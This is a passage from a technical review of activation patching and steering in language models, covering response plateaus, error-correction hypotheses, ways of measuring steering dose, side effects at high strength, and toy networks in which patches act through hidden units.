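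Janiak and colleagues also ran a broader test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. A straight curve has a slope of 1 everywhere. In Qwen2-0.5B, both prompts ended in the same token in every pair whose steepest slope was below 1.2, while the prompts ended in different tokens in pairs whose steepest slope was above 10. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the prompt pair, and the last token explains this pattern at least as well as meaning does, although Janiak and colleagues present it as evidence that the regions follow meaning. The low-slope pairs include "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common apart from the last word. After a single layer, the vector at the last position may still represent mainly the token itself.

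The curves were sharper in larger models of both families. The median of the individual pairs' steepest slopes rose too, so the average curve did not sharpen only because jumps lined up at the same α. In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. They sharpened during training, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. An untrained model contains the same activation functions, softmax and rescaling as a trained one, so these nonlinear functions are not sufficient to produce the step, which also depends on what the weights have learned.

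Janiak and colleagues also mapped two-dimensional slices of activation space, each passing through three real activations. They coloured every point by how closely the model's output there matched its output at each of the three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed, they formed solid patches with increasingly narrow borders, and in some slices a patch seemed to split in two.

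The MLPs in Qwen2 have gates, numbers that control how much of each neuron's signal passes through. Between α = 0 and α = 1, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, but the output typically jumped only once. A jump therefore does not come from one neuron switching on. Many of these gates may have changed sign because earlier layers had already jumped, so we can't tell from the count which neurons started the change.

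When Janiak and colleagues patched Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1, the curves were smoother but still had a marked jump near the middle. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. They name Gemma as a notable exception but don't show its curves.

The effect also depends on the path along which the activation is moved. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) describes a trained module that reconstructs the residual stream at layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B. One test moves the true activation towards the imperfect reconstruction and then past it, with α up to 2. Even at α = 0.25, the model's top token changed in 26.6 per cent of cases, and the KL divergence was 0.21. The output got worse gradually, with most of the damage done by about α = 0.75. These are aggregate figures, so the gradual curve could be made up of sudden jumps at different strengths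 for different tokens.

### Where the steps arise

Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, in the 2025 *Activation plateaus* project. They mixed the last-token vectors of two prompts that differ only in that token, and measured the result in later layers with a relative distance:

relative distance = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

Here x is the later-layer activation at a given strength, and A and B are the activations for the unmixed target and source prompts. If x is 1 unit from A and 9 from B, the relative distance is 0.1. The relative distance is 0 at A and 1 at B. Unlike Janiak and colleagues' measure, it uses both ends of the path. It doesn't show whether x lies between A and B, because any point equally far from both scores 0.5, even one far from anything the model normally produces.

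Recording this distance at every layer after the patch showed that the plateaus formed gradually, with each layer flattening the ends of the curve a little more and making the middle steeper. When Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded at the last layer and patched at different depths, earlier patches gave sharper steps. They then kept a fixed number of layers between the patch and the recording and moved both through the model. A larger gap gave a sharper step at any depth, though the early layers sharpened the curve more than the late ones.

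Slight nonlinearities can compound quickly over several layers. Suppose each layer takes a mixture a fraction s of the way from A to B and moves it to 3s² − 2s³. The two ends and the midpoint stay fixed. A mixture that starts at 0.25 moves to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. One that starts at 0.4 is at 0.20 after three layers. The slope at the midpoint rises from 1 to 3.4 over the same three layers. A quarter-strength patch therefore has almost no effect after three layers, even though no single layer has a sharp threshold.

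To find out which components of GPT-2 Large produce the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the attention output at each layer by replacing it with its average over all mixing strengths α. The curves changed only slightly. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared. Variation in the MLP outputs is therefore necessary for the plateaus and, with attention frozen, largely sufficient.

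Patching at the last token limits what attention could have contributed. The change cannot reach earlier positions, so the keys and values that the heads read from those positions stay the same at every α. In a patch at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, by contrast, attention has to carry the change to the final token, and a saturated softmax could itself produce a plateau. The MLP result may therefore not extend to such patches.

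LayerNorm, which rescales activations before each block, does not seem to cause the shape of the curves either, although in theory it can bend them. A version of GPT-2 Large with LayerNorm replaced by linear operations gave almost identical curves. But that version was fine-tuned from the ordinary model, so it may have kept behavior that the original learned with LayerNorm.

Two measurements inside the MLPs fit the freezing result. The MLPs' sensitivity to small changes in their input peaked at the same mixing strengths at which the output jumped. More neurons also switched between positive and non-positive output per unit of distance at those strengths than elsewhere on the path.

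### Error correction as an explanation

Heimersheim and Mendel had started from a theory that predicts plateaus. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. Each active feature therefore adds a little unwanted signal along many others. To compute with these features, the model has to suppress this interference while preserving the signal from active features. Small changes along generic directions should then have little effect, while changes along feature directions should have more.

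In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the second part of the prediction by comparing perturbations along one candidate feature direction with perturbations along a mixture of two. If the model preserves individual features but suppresses generic changes, a perturbation along the mixture should need to be larger than one along either direction alone to have the same effect.

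The main model was Gemma-2-9B. They took the last-token activations of 30 five-word-piece prompts at layer 2 and rotated each one by a growing angle while keeping its length constant. At the second-to-last layer they measured the L2 distance from the unperturbed activation and took the median over the 30 prompts. The plateau "breaks" at the angle where this median crosses a threshold, set at half the maximum response along the less responsive of the two directions. They repeated this for many proportions of the two directions and fitted the breaking points to a model of the response:

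R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p)

In this formula v is the change to the activation, the fᵢ are the candidate directions, the wᵢ are the model's sensitivities to them, and F turns the sum into a response. Because the formula adds up powers of the components of v, as in the mathematical L^p norm, the exponent p sets how a mixture compares with its parts. Take two directions at right angles, each scaled so that the plateau breaks at size 1. An even mixture of size r has a component of r/√2 along each, so it breaks the plateau when 2(r/√2)^p = 1, which gives

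r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2, the mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as a pure direction. With p = 3, it has to be 12 per cent larger, and this difference approaches 41 per cent as p grows. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that p = 2 would rule out the error correction that the theory needs. The response would then be a quadratic form, which can single out at most as many independent directions as the vector has dimensions, but under superposition there are more features than dimensions.

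The candidate features were contrastive directions, MELBO directions and sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and covered 33 concepts, including wealth, tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. MELBO is an unsupervised search for directions that change a later layer as much as possible. The SAE directions were the 33 most active in an autoencoder for Gemma. The controls were random directions, the main axes of variation in real activations (from principal component analysis, PCA) and average differences between randomly paired prompts. The last column of the table is the median exponent converted with the formula for r.

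| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 5% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −1% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0% |

The result for contrastive directions is the best supported. Their interval is well separated from the interval for random differences, which are constructed the same way except that their prompts share no concept. The mean for contrastive directions also stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the patched layer, the metric, the threshold or the source of the text, and in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The interval for MELBO overlaps those of the controls.

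A 5 per cent difference is small, but it would be larger for a change spread over many features, as the difference between two prompts presumably is. With p = 2.3, the formula gives 35 per cent for an even mixture of 100 directions. This extrapolation is a guess, because the experiments covered only pairs.

They also think the measured exponents are lower than the true ones, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a two-layer toy network with known features and 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity with them was about 0.8. The toy network has fixed random weights and an unusual activation function, and they put little weight on its exact values. In early attempts to find features by searching for high exponents, they found directions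 that had high exponents but did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p > 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's choice of Gemma is surprising because Gemma was the exception in Janiak and colleagues' results. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Janiak and colleagues measured after the last layer, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided because it behaves atypically. They also moved activations between two prompts instead of rotating them in a fixed direction. Neither team tested whether these differences explain the results.

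### Other explanations for plateaus

The exponents are evidence about whether the model treats some directions specially, but they do not show why plateaus exist, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge. Training may have made the model robust to small changes around familiar activations. Natural activations may also lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may move nearby points back towards it without having any fixed feature directions. Either could happen without the kind of error correction the theory describes.

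Lawrence Chan, in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, argued that plateaus around real activations should be expected even without superposition. He reasoned that a model that answers correctly has to give similar outputs for many slightly different inputs, while training doesn't require it to be consistent around activations that never occur. Heimersheim replied that this explains why the model would be insensitive but not how it achieves this. He still thought some form of error correction was needed to explain the results, though he allowed that something as simple as ReLU neurons with thresholds might be enough.

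The later experiments narrow down how the plateaus arise more than why they do. Gradual sharpening through the MLPs would fit with suppressing interference, with learned robustness, and with a pull back towards a surface of natural activations. The long plateaus around real activations and the shorter ones around synthetic and artificial activations do not distinguish between these explanations either. All three imply that, in a patching experiment, a small change at an early site can shrink as it passes through the later layers.

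### Plateaus in a patching experiment

A weak patch can show no effect at a site that matters a lot. Suppose the effect of patching a late site grows linearly with α, reaching 0.6 at a full patch (α = 1). Patching an early site has no effect up to α = 0.4, then the effect rises steadily to 1 at α = 0.6 and stays there.

| α | Late site | Early site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
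| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In this invented example, only the late site appears to matter at quarter strength, but the order changes near α = 0.45, and the early site has the larger effect at half strength and above. None of these studies ranked sites at several strengths, but their measured curves suggest that a comparison at one small α would tend to underrate early layers, because steps are sharper for early patches than for late ones. Comparing models at one small α could likewise make a site look less important in the larger model only because its curve is steeper there.

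Attribution patching has the same weakness, which may partly explain why Zhang and Wang found such large errors for whole residual vectors. A plateau near α = 1 causes the opposite mistake. If reducing the patch from full strength to three quarters doesn't change the output, the last quarter of δ may still carry information, because the output may already have reached the plateau by α = 0.75.

Sweeping α shows where an effect begins, but in these experiments it does not identify what produced the effect. L2 distance at the end of the model combines every change in the final vector, including changes that have no bearing on the answer under study, and Janiak and colleagues plotted the logit difference for only three prompt pairs. Freezing all the MLPs implicates them as a group but does not identify which neurons read the patched information. The mixtures in the middle may also be off-distribution,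 so a clean step from one prediction to the other does not show that the model switched between them by its usual mechanism.

The curves also come from moving an entire residual vector. Replacing a single attention head's output may move the residual stream only a short distance, so even a full patch of one head could leave it inside the plateau.

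## Effects beyond full strength: scaled and added activations

When a full patch leaves the output on a plateau, a researcher can raise α above 1 to test whether a stronger intervention has an effect. At α = 3, for example, the inserted vector lies beyond the source activation by twice the length of δ and may be far off-distribution.

Multiplying a feature by a constant c is equivalent to patching it at strength α = 1 − c from a source run in which the feature is absent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewriting its MLP activity as a large set of features, many of them tied to a recognisable concept. It tested whether a group of features mattered by clamping each one to a negative multiple of its original value. Suppose a feature has the value 3. Setting it to 0 is a full patch, with α = 1. Setting it to −6, a multiple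 of −2, moves it three times as far, so α = 3. These features are normally zero or positive, so every negative multiple is outside their natural range.

Activation steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to the residual stream, usually at every token while the model writes a long answer. Most steering research aims to control behaviour rather than explain it, but most of the measurements at high strength come from this research.

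### Units of dose

The strength of an intervention depends on more than its coefficient. In the invented example below, a researcher adds a vector v of length 1 with a coefficient of 8 at two layers of the same model. δ is the average difference between two groups of prompts, and the standard deviation measures how much activations on ordinary text vary along v.

| | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
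| Typical length of the residual vector | 20 | 160 |
| Length of δ | 4 | 16 |
| Natural standard deviation along v | 2 | 4 |
| Dose as a share of the residual vector's length | 40% | 5% |
| Dose in multiples of δ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dose in natural standard deviations | 4 | 2 |

Matching the doses in one unit does not match them in the others. Reaching 40 per cent of the vector's length takes a coefficient of 64 at layer 24, which is 16 standard deviations at that layer, compared with 4 standard deviations at layer 8.

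Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses the share of length, which can be written as

η = |α| m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector before scaling and r is the average length of unsteered residual vectors at that layer. This makes layers and models easier to compare, but it ignores how much the activations vary in the chosen direction. A dose of η = 0.4 could be ordinary in a direction along which the stream varies a lot, and extreme in one along which it hardly varies.

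Some methods rotate the activation instead of adding to it, and *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the angle of rotation as a common scale for such methods. Adding a vector at right angles to the activation also rotates it, by arctan η, which is 45 degrees at η = 1, 63 degrees at η = 2, and below 90 degrees at any dose. Later layers rescale their input, so doubling an already large dose changes the rescaled input little.

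Steering strength can also be measured in multiples of the highest value that a feature takes on natural text. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for the Eiffel Tower, whose highest recorded value was 4.77. At a coefficient of 8, or 1.7 times that value, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure. At 11, or 2.3 times, it produced repetitive gibberish. But when asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11. These are single answers, but they suggest that the average effect across prompts could rise gradually with the coefficient even if each prompt has its own sharp threshold.

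Coefficients above 20 nearly always produced gibberish. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times the highest natural value in Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which a larger model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, so strengths measured in multiples of that value don't carry over between models either. Louapre found that the best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activations, and that only a narrow range around it was usable.

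### Target effect and general damage

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of these curves for a simplified model with no rescaling and with logits that are linear in its activations. They measured damage by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. This model fits its training data perfectly, so no small change can improve it. The damage therefore starts out proportional to α², as Kullback–Leibler divergence does.

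As the intervention gets stronger, the probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most individual tokens peak and then fall as a few other tokens gain most of the probability. A patching experiment that tracks the probability of one answer could show the same fall above α = 1, which would not show that the patched component suppresses that answer.

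Rescaling makes real transformers behave differently from the simplified model at very high strength. When v is added at every position, the vector before the final rescaling is the original activation, plus αv, plus the changes that steering causes in the outputs of later layers. Those changes stay bounded because each layer rescales its input, so αv outweighs everything else as α grows. If αv is ten times as long as the rest and at right angles to it, the sum points within 6 degrees of v. In the limit, the logits depend only on v and are the same for every prompt. A response curve can therefore flatten at large α for a different reason than it does near α = 0.

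Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models. They steered towards 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, and sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength. A second model judged whether the concept was present. As strength increased, the frequency of the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most probable output and the text degenerated. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose on both sides of zero and flattened at high strength in every model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar decline in quality on the newer Qwen3.6-27B. When every token was steered equally, cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients and a judge found the text less coherent.

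Raj measured the trade-off on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj tested seven mean-difference vectors, for behaviours such as flattery, refusal and hallucination, at strengths (α) from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each model, behaviour and direction, Raj considered only strengths that kept the loss on each of three general benchmarks within a set limit, judged by the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. From these, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on multiple-choice answers, then checked the choice on new questions.

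| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable nonzero strength | Of these, passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Steering's average effect on behaviour was stable. Across the 109 distinct settings, it moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 when Raj chose the strengths and by 0.124 on new questions. Most failures under the one-point limit came from the benchmarks. Raj acknowledges that some of these may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

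The settings chosen under the three-point limit protected the three benchmarks but not other abilities. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and larger doses η tended to come with larger losses (a rank correlation of 0.82). Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, but the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions.

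### Answers lost at high strength

Strong steering can prevent the model from giving a scorable answer. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questionnaires as 100 different people. In the original psychology experiment, participants first wrote about an event, such as a time when they felt grateful or had no control. Fan skipped the writing and, at each of three successive layers, added a vector of length β along the average difference between the activations for two kinds of human-written texts. If the three directions nearly coincide, the added vectors sum to a length close to 3β.

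In the manipulation check, respondents rate how strongly they feel the intended state, from 1 to 7. The average rose at every step in the gratitude experiment. In the other experiment, the average sense of control fell at every step, as intended. The share of usable answers dropped to 72 and 77 per cent at the highest dose. The ranges below run from the average over all 100 people if every missing answer were a 1 to the average if they were all 7s.

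| β | Gratitude | Usable | Possible range | Sense of control | Usable | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 100% | 3.85 | 4.25 | 97% | 4.15–4.33 |
| 1.8 | 3.97 | 100% | 3.97 | 3.14 | 97% | 3.08–3.26 |
| 2.5 | 4.55 | 100% | 4.55 | 2.92 | 93% | 2.79–3.21 |
| 3.2 | 5.72 | 97% | 5.58–5.76 | 2.86 | 91% | 2.69–3.23 |
| 3.9 | 6.19 | 72% | 4.74–6.42 | 2.39 | 77% | 2.07–3.45 |

The rise in gratitude up to β = 3.2 holds whatever the missing answers would have been, but the change at the last step does not. For the sense of control, only the drop from no injection to the lowest dose holds regardless of the missing answers, because the ranges of possible values for all four doses overlap. These ranges account only for the missing answers, not sampling error.

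The last rise in gratitude could be due entirely to lost answers. Suppose the 72 people with usable answers at β = 3.9 had already averaged 6.19 at β = 3.2. The other 25 people with usable answers at β = 3.2 would then have averaged 4.37, which is quite possible. The published average would rise from 5.72 to 6.19 because these lower scorers dropped out, even if the extra dose had no effect on the rest. Plotting the scores of the same 72 people at every dose would test this.

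The bias can also go the other way if the people most affected by the injection are the ones whose answers break down, because the remaining answers then understate the effect. Fan compared each person with the same person in other conditions, which removes differences between people but still leaves out those whose answers failed. Fan also allowed two attempts in the gratitude experiment and three in the other, which hides some of the failures. If repeated attempts failed independently, the proportion of first attempts that succeeded may have been as low as 47 and 39 per cent, respectively.

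*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) instead discards any steering condition in which the model completes fewer than 80 per cent of its tasks. That rule would remove Fan's highest dose from both curves. It would keep a condition with 20 per cent of its answers missing, although on a seven-point scale the missing answers leave the average uncertain by 1.2 points.

In a test of free-form answers, Raj compared negative steering, no steering and positive steering on the same prompt, and excluded all three answers if any failed to finish. This keeps the prompts the same in each condition, but the averages then describe only prompts for which all three answers finished. The rule removed 12 of 288 sets, all from Llama 3.1. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by plotting the failure rate as a separate curve beside the scores of the remaining answers.

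### Recovery while steering continues

An intervention of constant size can also lose some of its effect partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, boosted SAE features unrelated to the prompt. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the boost was still on.

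For each feature, they looked for the boost at which the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. The judge model scored even meaningless text as an attempt, so incoherent answers lowered the average instead of being excluded. At this boost, the 70-billion-parameter model restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8 per cent the new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

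McKenzie and colleagues also tested ten strengths, this time giving every feature the same boost. Successful restarts peaked at 1.0 per cent of answers, with a boost slightly below the average threshold. A peak makes sense because weak boosts leave little to correct and strong ones cause repetition. But with about 226 answers at each strength, 1.0 per cent is roughly two answers, so the strength at which the peak occurs is very uncertain.

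Off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so the model does not need to detect the boost. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. Steering hinders restarting. With it on, the model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about 50 per cent of those restarts improved the answer.

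They then tested whether on-topic text alone keeps the answer on track after a restart. Steered text with no earlier on-topic passage scored 8.7 out of 100, steered text that continued an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. They conclude that on-topic context explains about half of the recovery. But they count an answer as resistant only if its score improved, so the 54.5 comes only from answers that improved. The steered continuations were not selected this way, which could account for part of the remaining gap.

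This kind of recovery may flatten the curve in a patching experiment that scores whole answers, but an experiment that measures only the next token cannot detect it. Explicit restarts are too rare to flatten the curve much, though McKenzie and colleagues did not count recoveries without an explicit restart.

### Two readings of a strong effect

Suppose a full patch has no effect but a patch at α = 4 changes the answer. The patched direction may matter, but later layers suppress modest changes to it or another component compensates for them, so only a large change affects the answer. Alternatively, the large change may put the model in a state that it never enters on natural text, and the changed answer is a reaction to that state, perhaps through a hidden pathway.

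Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They needed larger injections when the substituted place was not a US state, and suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into the circuit that handles this prompt. The larger injections may have changed the answer through that circuit or by some other route.

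A researcher can start by measuring the range of values that activations take along the direction on ordinary text. If the effect appears at a value within this range, the second reading is much less plausible, though the rest of the residual stream may still be unusual. The researcher can also find texts that reach this value and check whether the model's output changes in the same way.

Control directions can rule out general disruption as the cause of an effect. Raj compared the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, and with others scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The controls' average effects were close to zero in every model, at most 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the steering vectors. This shows that the direction matters, but not that the model uses it without steering.

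Changing the site while keeping the strength the same tests whether an effect depends on where the intervention is made. In a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features for the planned last word and injected a feature for "green". This changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break before the second line, where the planning features are normally active. The lack of effect at other tokens suggests that the size of the push alone does not explain the change.

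Fan's experiment lets us compare the side effects of injection with those of a writing task that induces the same feeling. At about β = 2.7, injection matched the task's effect on the gratitude check. But even at β = 2.5, the score for elevation, a related feeling of being uplifted, was 4.48, compared with 3.70 after writing. Injecting the opposite of the lack-of-control direction lowered the desire for predictability from 5.29 to 4.73, while the two writing tasks left it nearly the same, at 5.50 and 5.38. Injection and writing therefore induced different states. This is partly because Fan averaged over the writing instructions as well as the texts, so the vector carries topic and wording along with emotion.

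Changing the question would also help show whether the model is still combining the injected information with the prompt. It is if the injected California features make it answer "Sacramento" when the prompt asks for the capital and "Los Angeles" when the prompt asks for the largest city. If the answer is the same for every question, the injection is probably so large that v alone determines the output. Even answers that fit each question could come from a route that the model does not use on natural text.

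## Constructed examples in which a patch gives the right answer by an unused route

Researchers rarely know in advance which route a trained language model uses to produce an answer, so they cannot easily tell whether a patch has used the same one. They can calculate each unit's contribution to the output if the network is small enough to work through by hand. Such examples show that a patch can produce the right answer, and even the expected response curve, through units or directions that contribute nothing to the output on natural inputs.

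### How copying coordinates produces unnatural activations

In Grant and colleagues' disc example, copying one coordinate between two natural points gives a point √2 radii from the centre, the farthest such a patch can land. For two points chosen at random from the whole disc, about 9.5 per cent of patches land outside it.

A weaker patch can still move the activation outside the disc. In the worst case, the source is at (r, 0) and the target at (0, r), relative to the centre. Patching the first coordinate at strength α gives (αr, r), which is r√(1 + α²) from the centre and therefore outside the disc for every α above zero. Mixing both coordinates would keep the result inside the disc, on the straight line between the two points.

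The general proof identifies the sets of activations that a coordinate patch can never leave. Starting from any activation in such a set, patching one coordinate at a time can give each coordinate any value it takes elsewhere in the set. The set must therefore contain every combination of its coordinates' values. If it also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it is a box aligned with the axes. The same reasoning applies to the rotated coordinates that DAS learns. When coordinates respond to the same features of a prompt, their values are unlikely to occur in every combination, so real activations probably do not fill such a box.

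### When divergence matters

An unnatural activation may leave the model's computation unchanged. Suppose a patch adds an unnatural part v to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation ψ. Its behavioural null space, for a set of activations X, contains every change v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at every x in X. They call divergence from natural activations within this space harmless to many claims about what ψ computes.

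Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Suppose natural inputs produce the pairs (1, 1) and (5, 3), and only the sign of the second coordinate affects the output. Copying the second coordinate of the first pair into the second pair gives (5, 1), which no natural input produces, but the second coordinate is still positive, so the output stays the same.

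Pernicious divergence, in contrast, activates a hidden pathway (a unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs) or causes a dormant behavioural change, which alters the output in some contexts but has no visible effect in others.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. When Wv = 0, the individual products of weights and activations may still be large but cancel when summed. The divergence is then harmless to a claim about the layer's output but not to a claim about which units produce it. A change can also affect an intermediate layer without affecting the final output. A researcher who wants to show that a direction has no effect has to push activations along it, perhaps beyond their natural range. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences can cover every possible claim.

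### A network with three hidden units

Grant and colleagues built a network that receives an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and passes it to three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. The network has only four natural activations, two for each class, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2 below. The average of the two class-A activations minus the average of the two class-B activations is

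δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

Adding δ to a class-B activation should turn it into class A.

| Activation | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

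The intervention succeeds on both class-B activations. For B1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. Unit 3 switches on partly because the intervention makes h₄ negative, which never happens naturally. For B2, the score comes from unit 1, as it does for A1. A researcher who looked only at the predicted class would count two successes and miss that they come from different units.

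To confirm that the result for B1 depends on divergence, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point on the line between A1 and A2, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and has a score of zero. But B2 + δ moves to the same point and its score also falls to zero, although unit 3 did not contribute to it. The point is the average of the two class-A activations, so the network fails to classify even that average as A. Setting unit 3 to zero is a clearer test, because it reduces the score for B1 + δ to zero but leaves the score for B2 + δ at 0.25.

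To show a dormant change, Grant and colleagues replace the single score with three class scores and add a number c that represents the context:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. For B1 + δ, the scores for A and B are both 0.25 and the score for C is c − 0.5. The network answers A, as intended, when c is below 0.75, and C when c is above it. Without the patch, the network answers C for B1 only when c exceeds 1.25. Tests with small c would show a successful patch and miss the lower threshold for C.

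### The same curve from two routes

Grant and colleagues apply δ at full strength only, but their weights also determine what happens at other strengths. The curves below are calculations from those weights. With αδ added to B1, the inputs to the three units, before the ReLU, are 0.25α − 0.5, 0.5α − 0.5 and 1.5α − 1. Up to α = 1, only the input to unit 3 ever becomes positive, so the score is

max(0, 1.5α − 1)

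Now take B1 as the target and the natural activation A1 as the source. The mixture is (α, 0, 1, 0), and up to α = 1 only unit 1 becomes active. The score is

max(0, 0.75α − 0.5)

| α | B1 plus α times the mean difference | Part from unit 3 | B1 mixed with A1 | Part from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

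Both effects begin at α = 2/3. When each score is divided by its value at α = 1, both follow the curve max(0, 3α − 2) up to full strength. A researcher therefore could not tell the hidden route from the natural one by comparing normalised curves over this range.

The onset also varies among the natural routes. Mixing B1 with A2 acts through unit 2 and has an effect starting at α = 0.5. Adding αδ to B2 acts through unit 1, and its effect is linear from α = 0. The onset therefore can't be used to tell whether a patch works through a hidden pathway.

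Patching beyond full strength can activate a hidden route in addition to the natural one. In the mixture of B1 and A1, unit 3 switches on when α passes 1, and at α = 1.5 it supplies 0.5 of the total score of 1.125. When αδ is added to B2, unit 3 switches on at α = 4/3 and supplies half the score at α = 2. The natural route found at full strength therefore may not explain all of a larger effect at higher strength.

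Even a perfectly straight curve can come from the wrong route. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and only its sign matters. On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal and cancel, so h₃ and h₄ determine the output. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the target, with an output of 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, with an output of −1. Patching only h₂ at strength α gives an output of 1 − 2α. Patching h₃ and h₄ together gives 1 − 2α as well. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. It would require the weights that produce h₁ and h₂ to be proportional to each other, or inputs that vary in only a few directions.

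### When mixing keeps a silent unit silent

Mixing two natural activations does offer some protection against hidden units. Suppose a unit's input z is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. Along the path from target to source,

z(α) = (1 − α)z_target + αz_source

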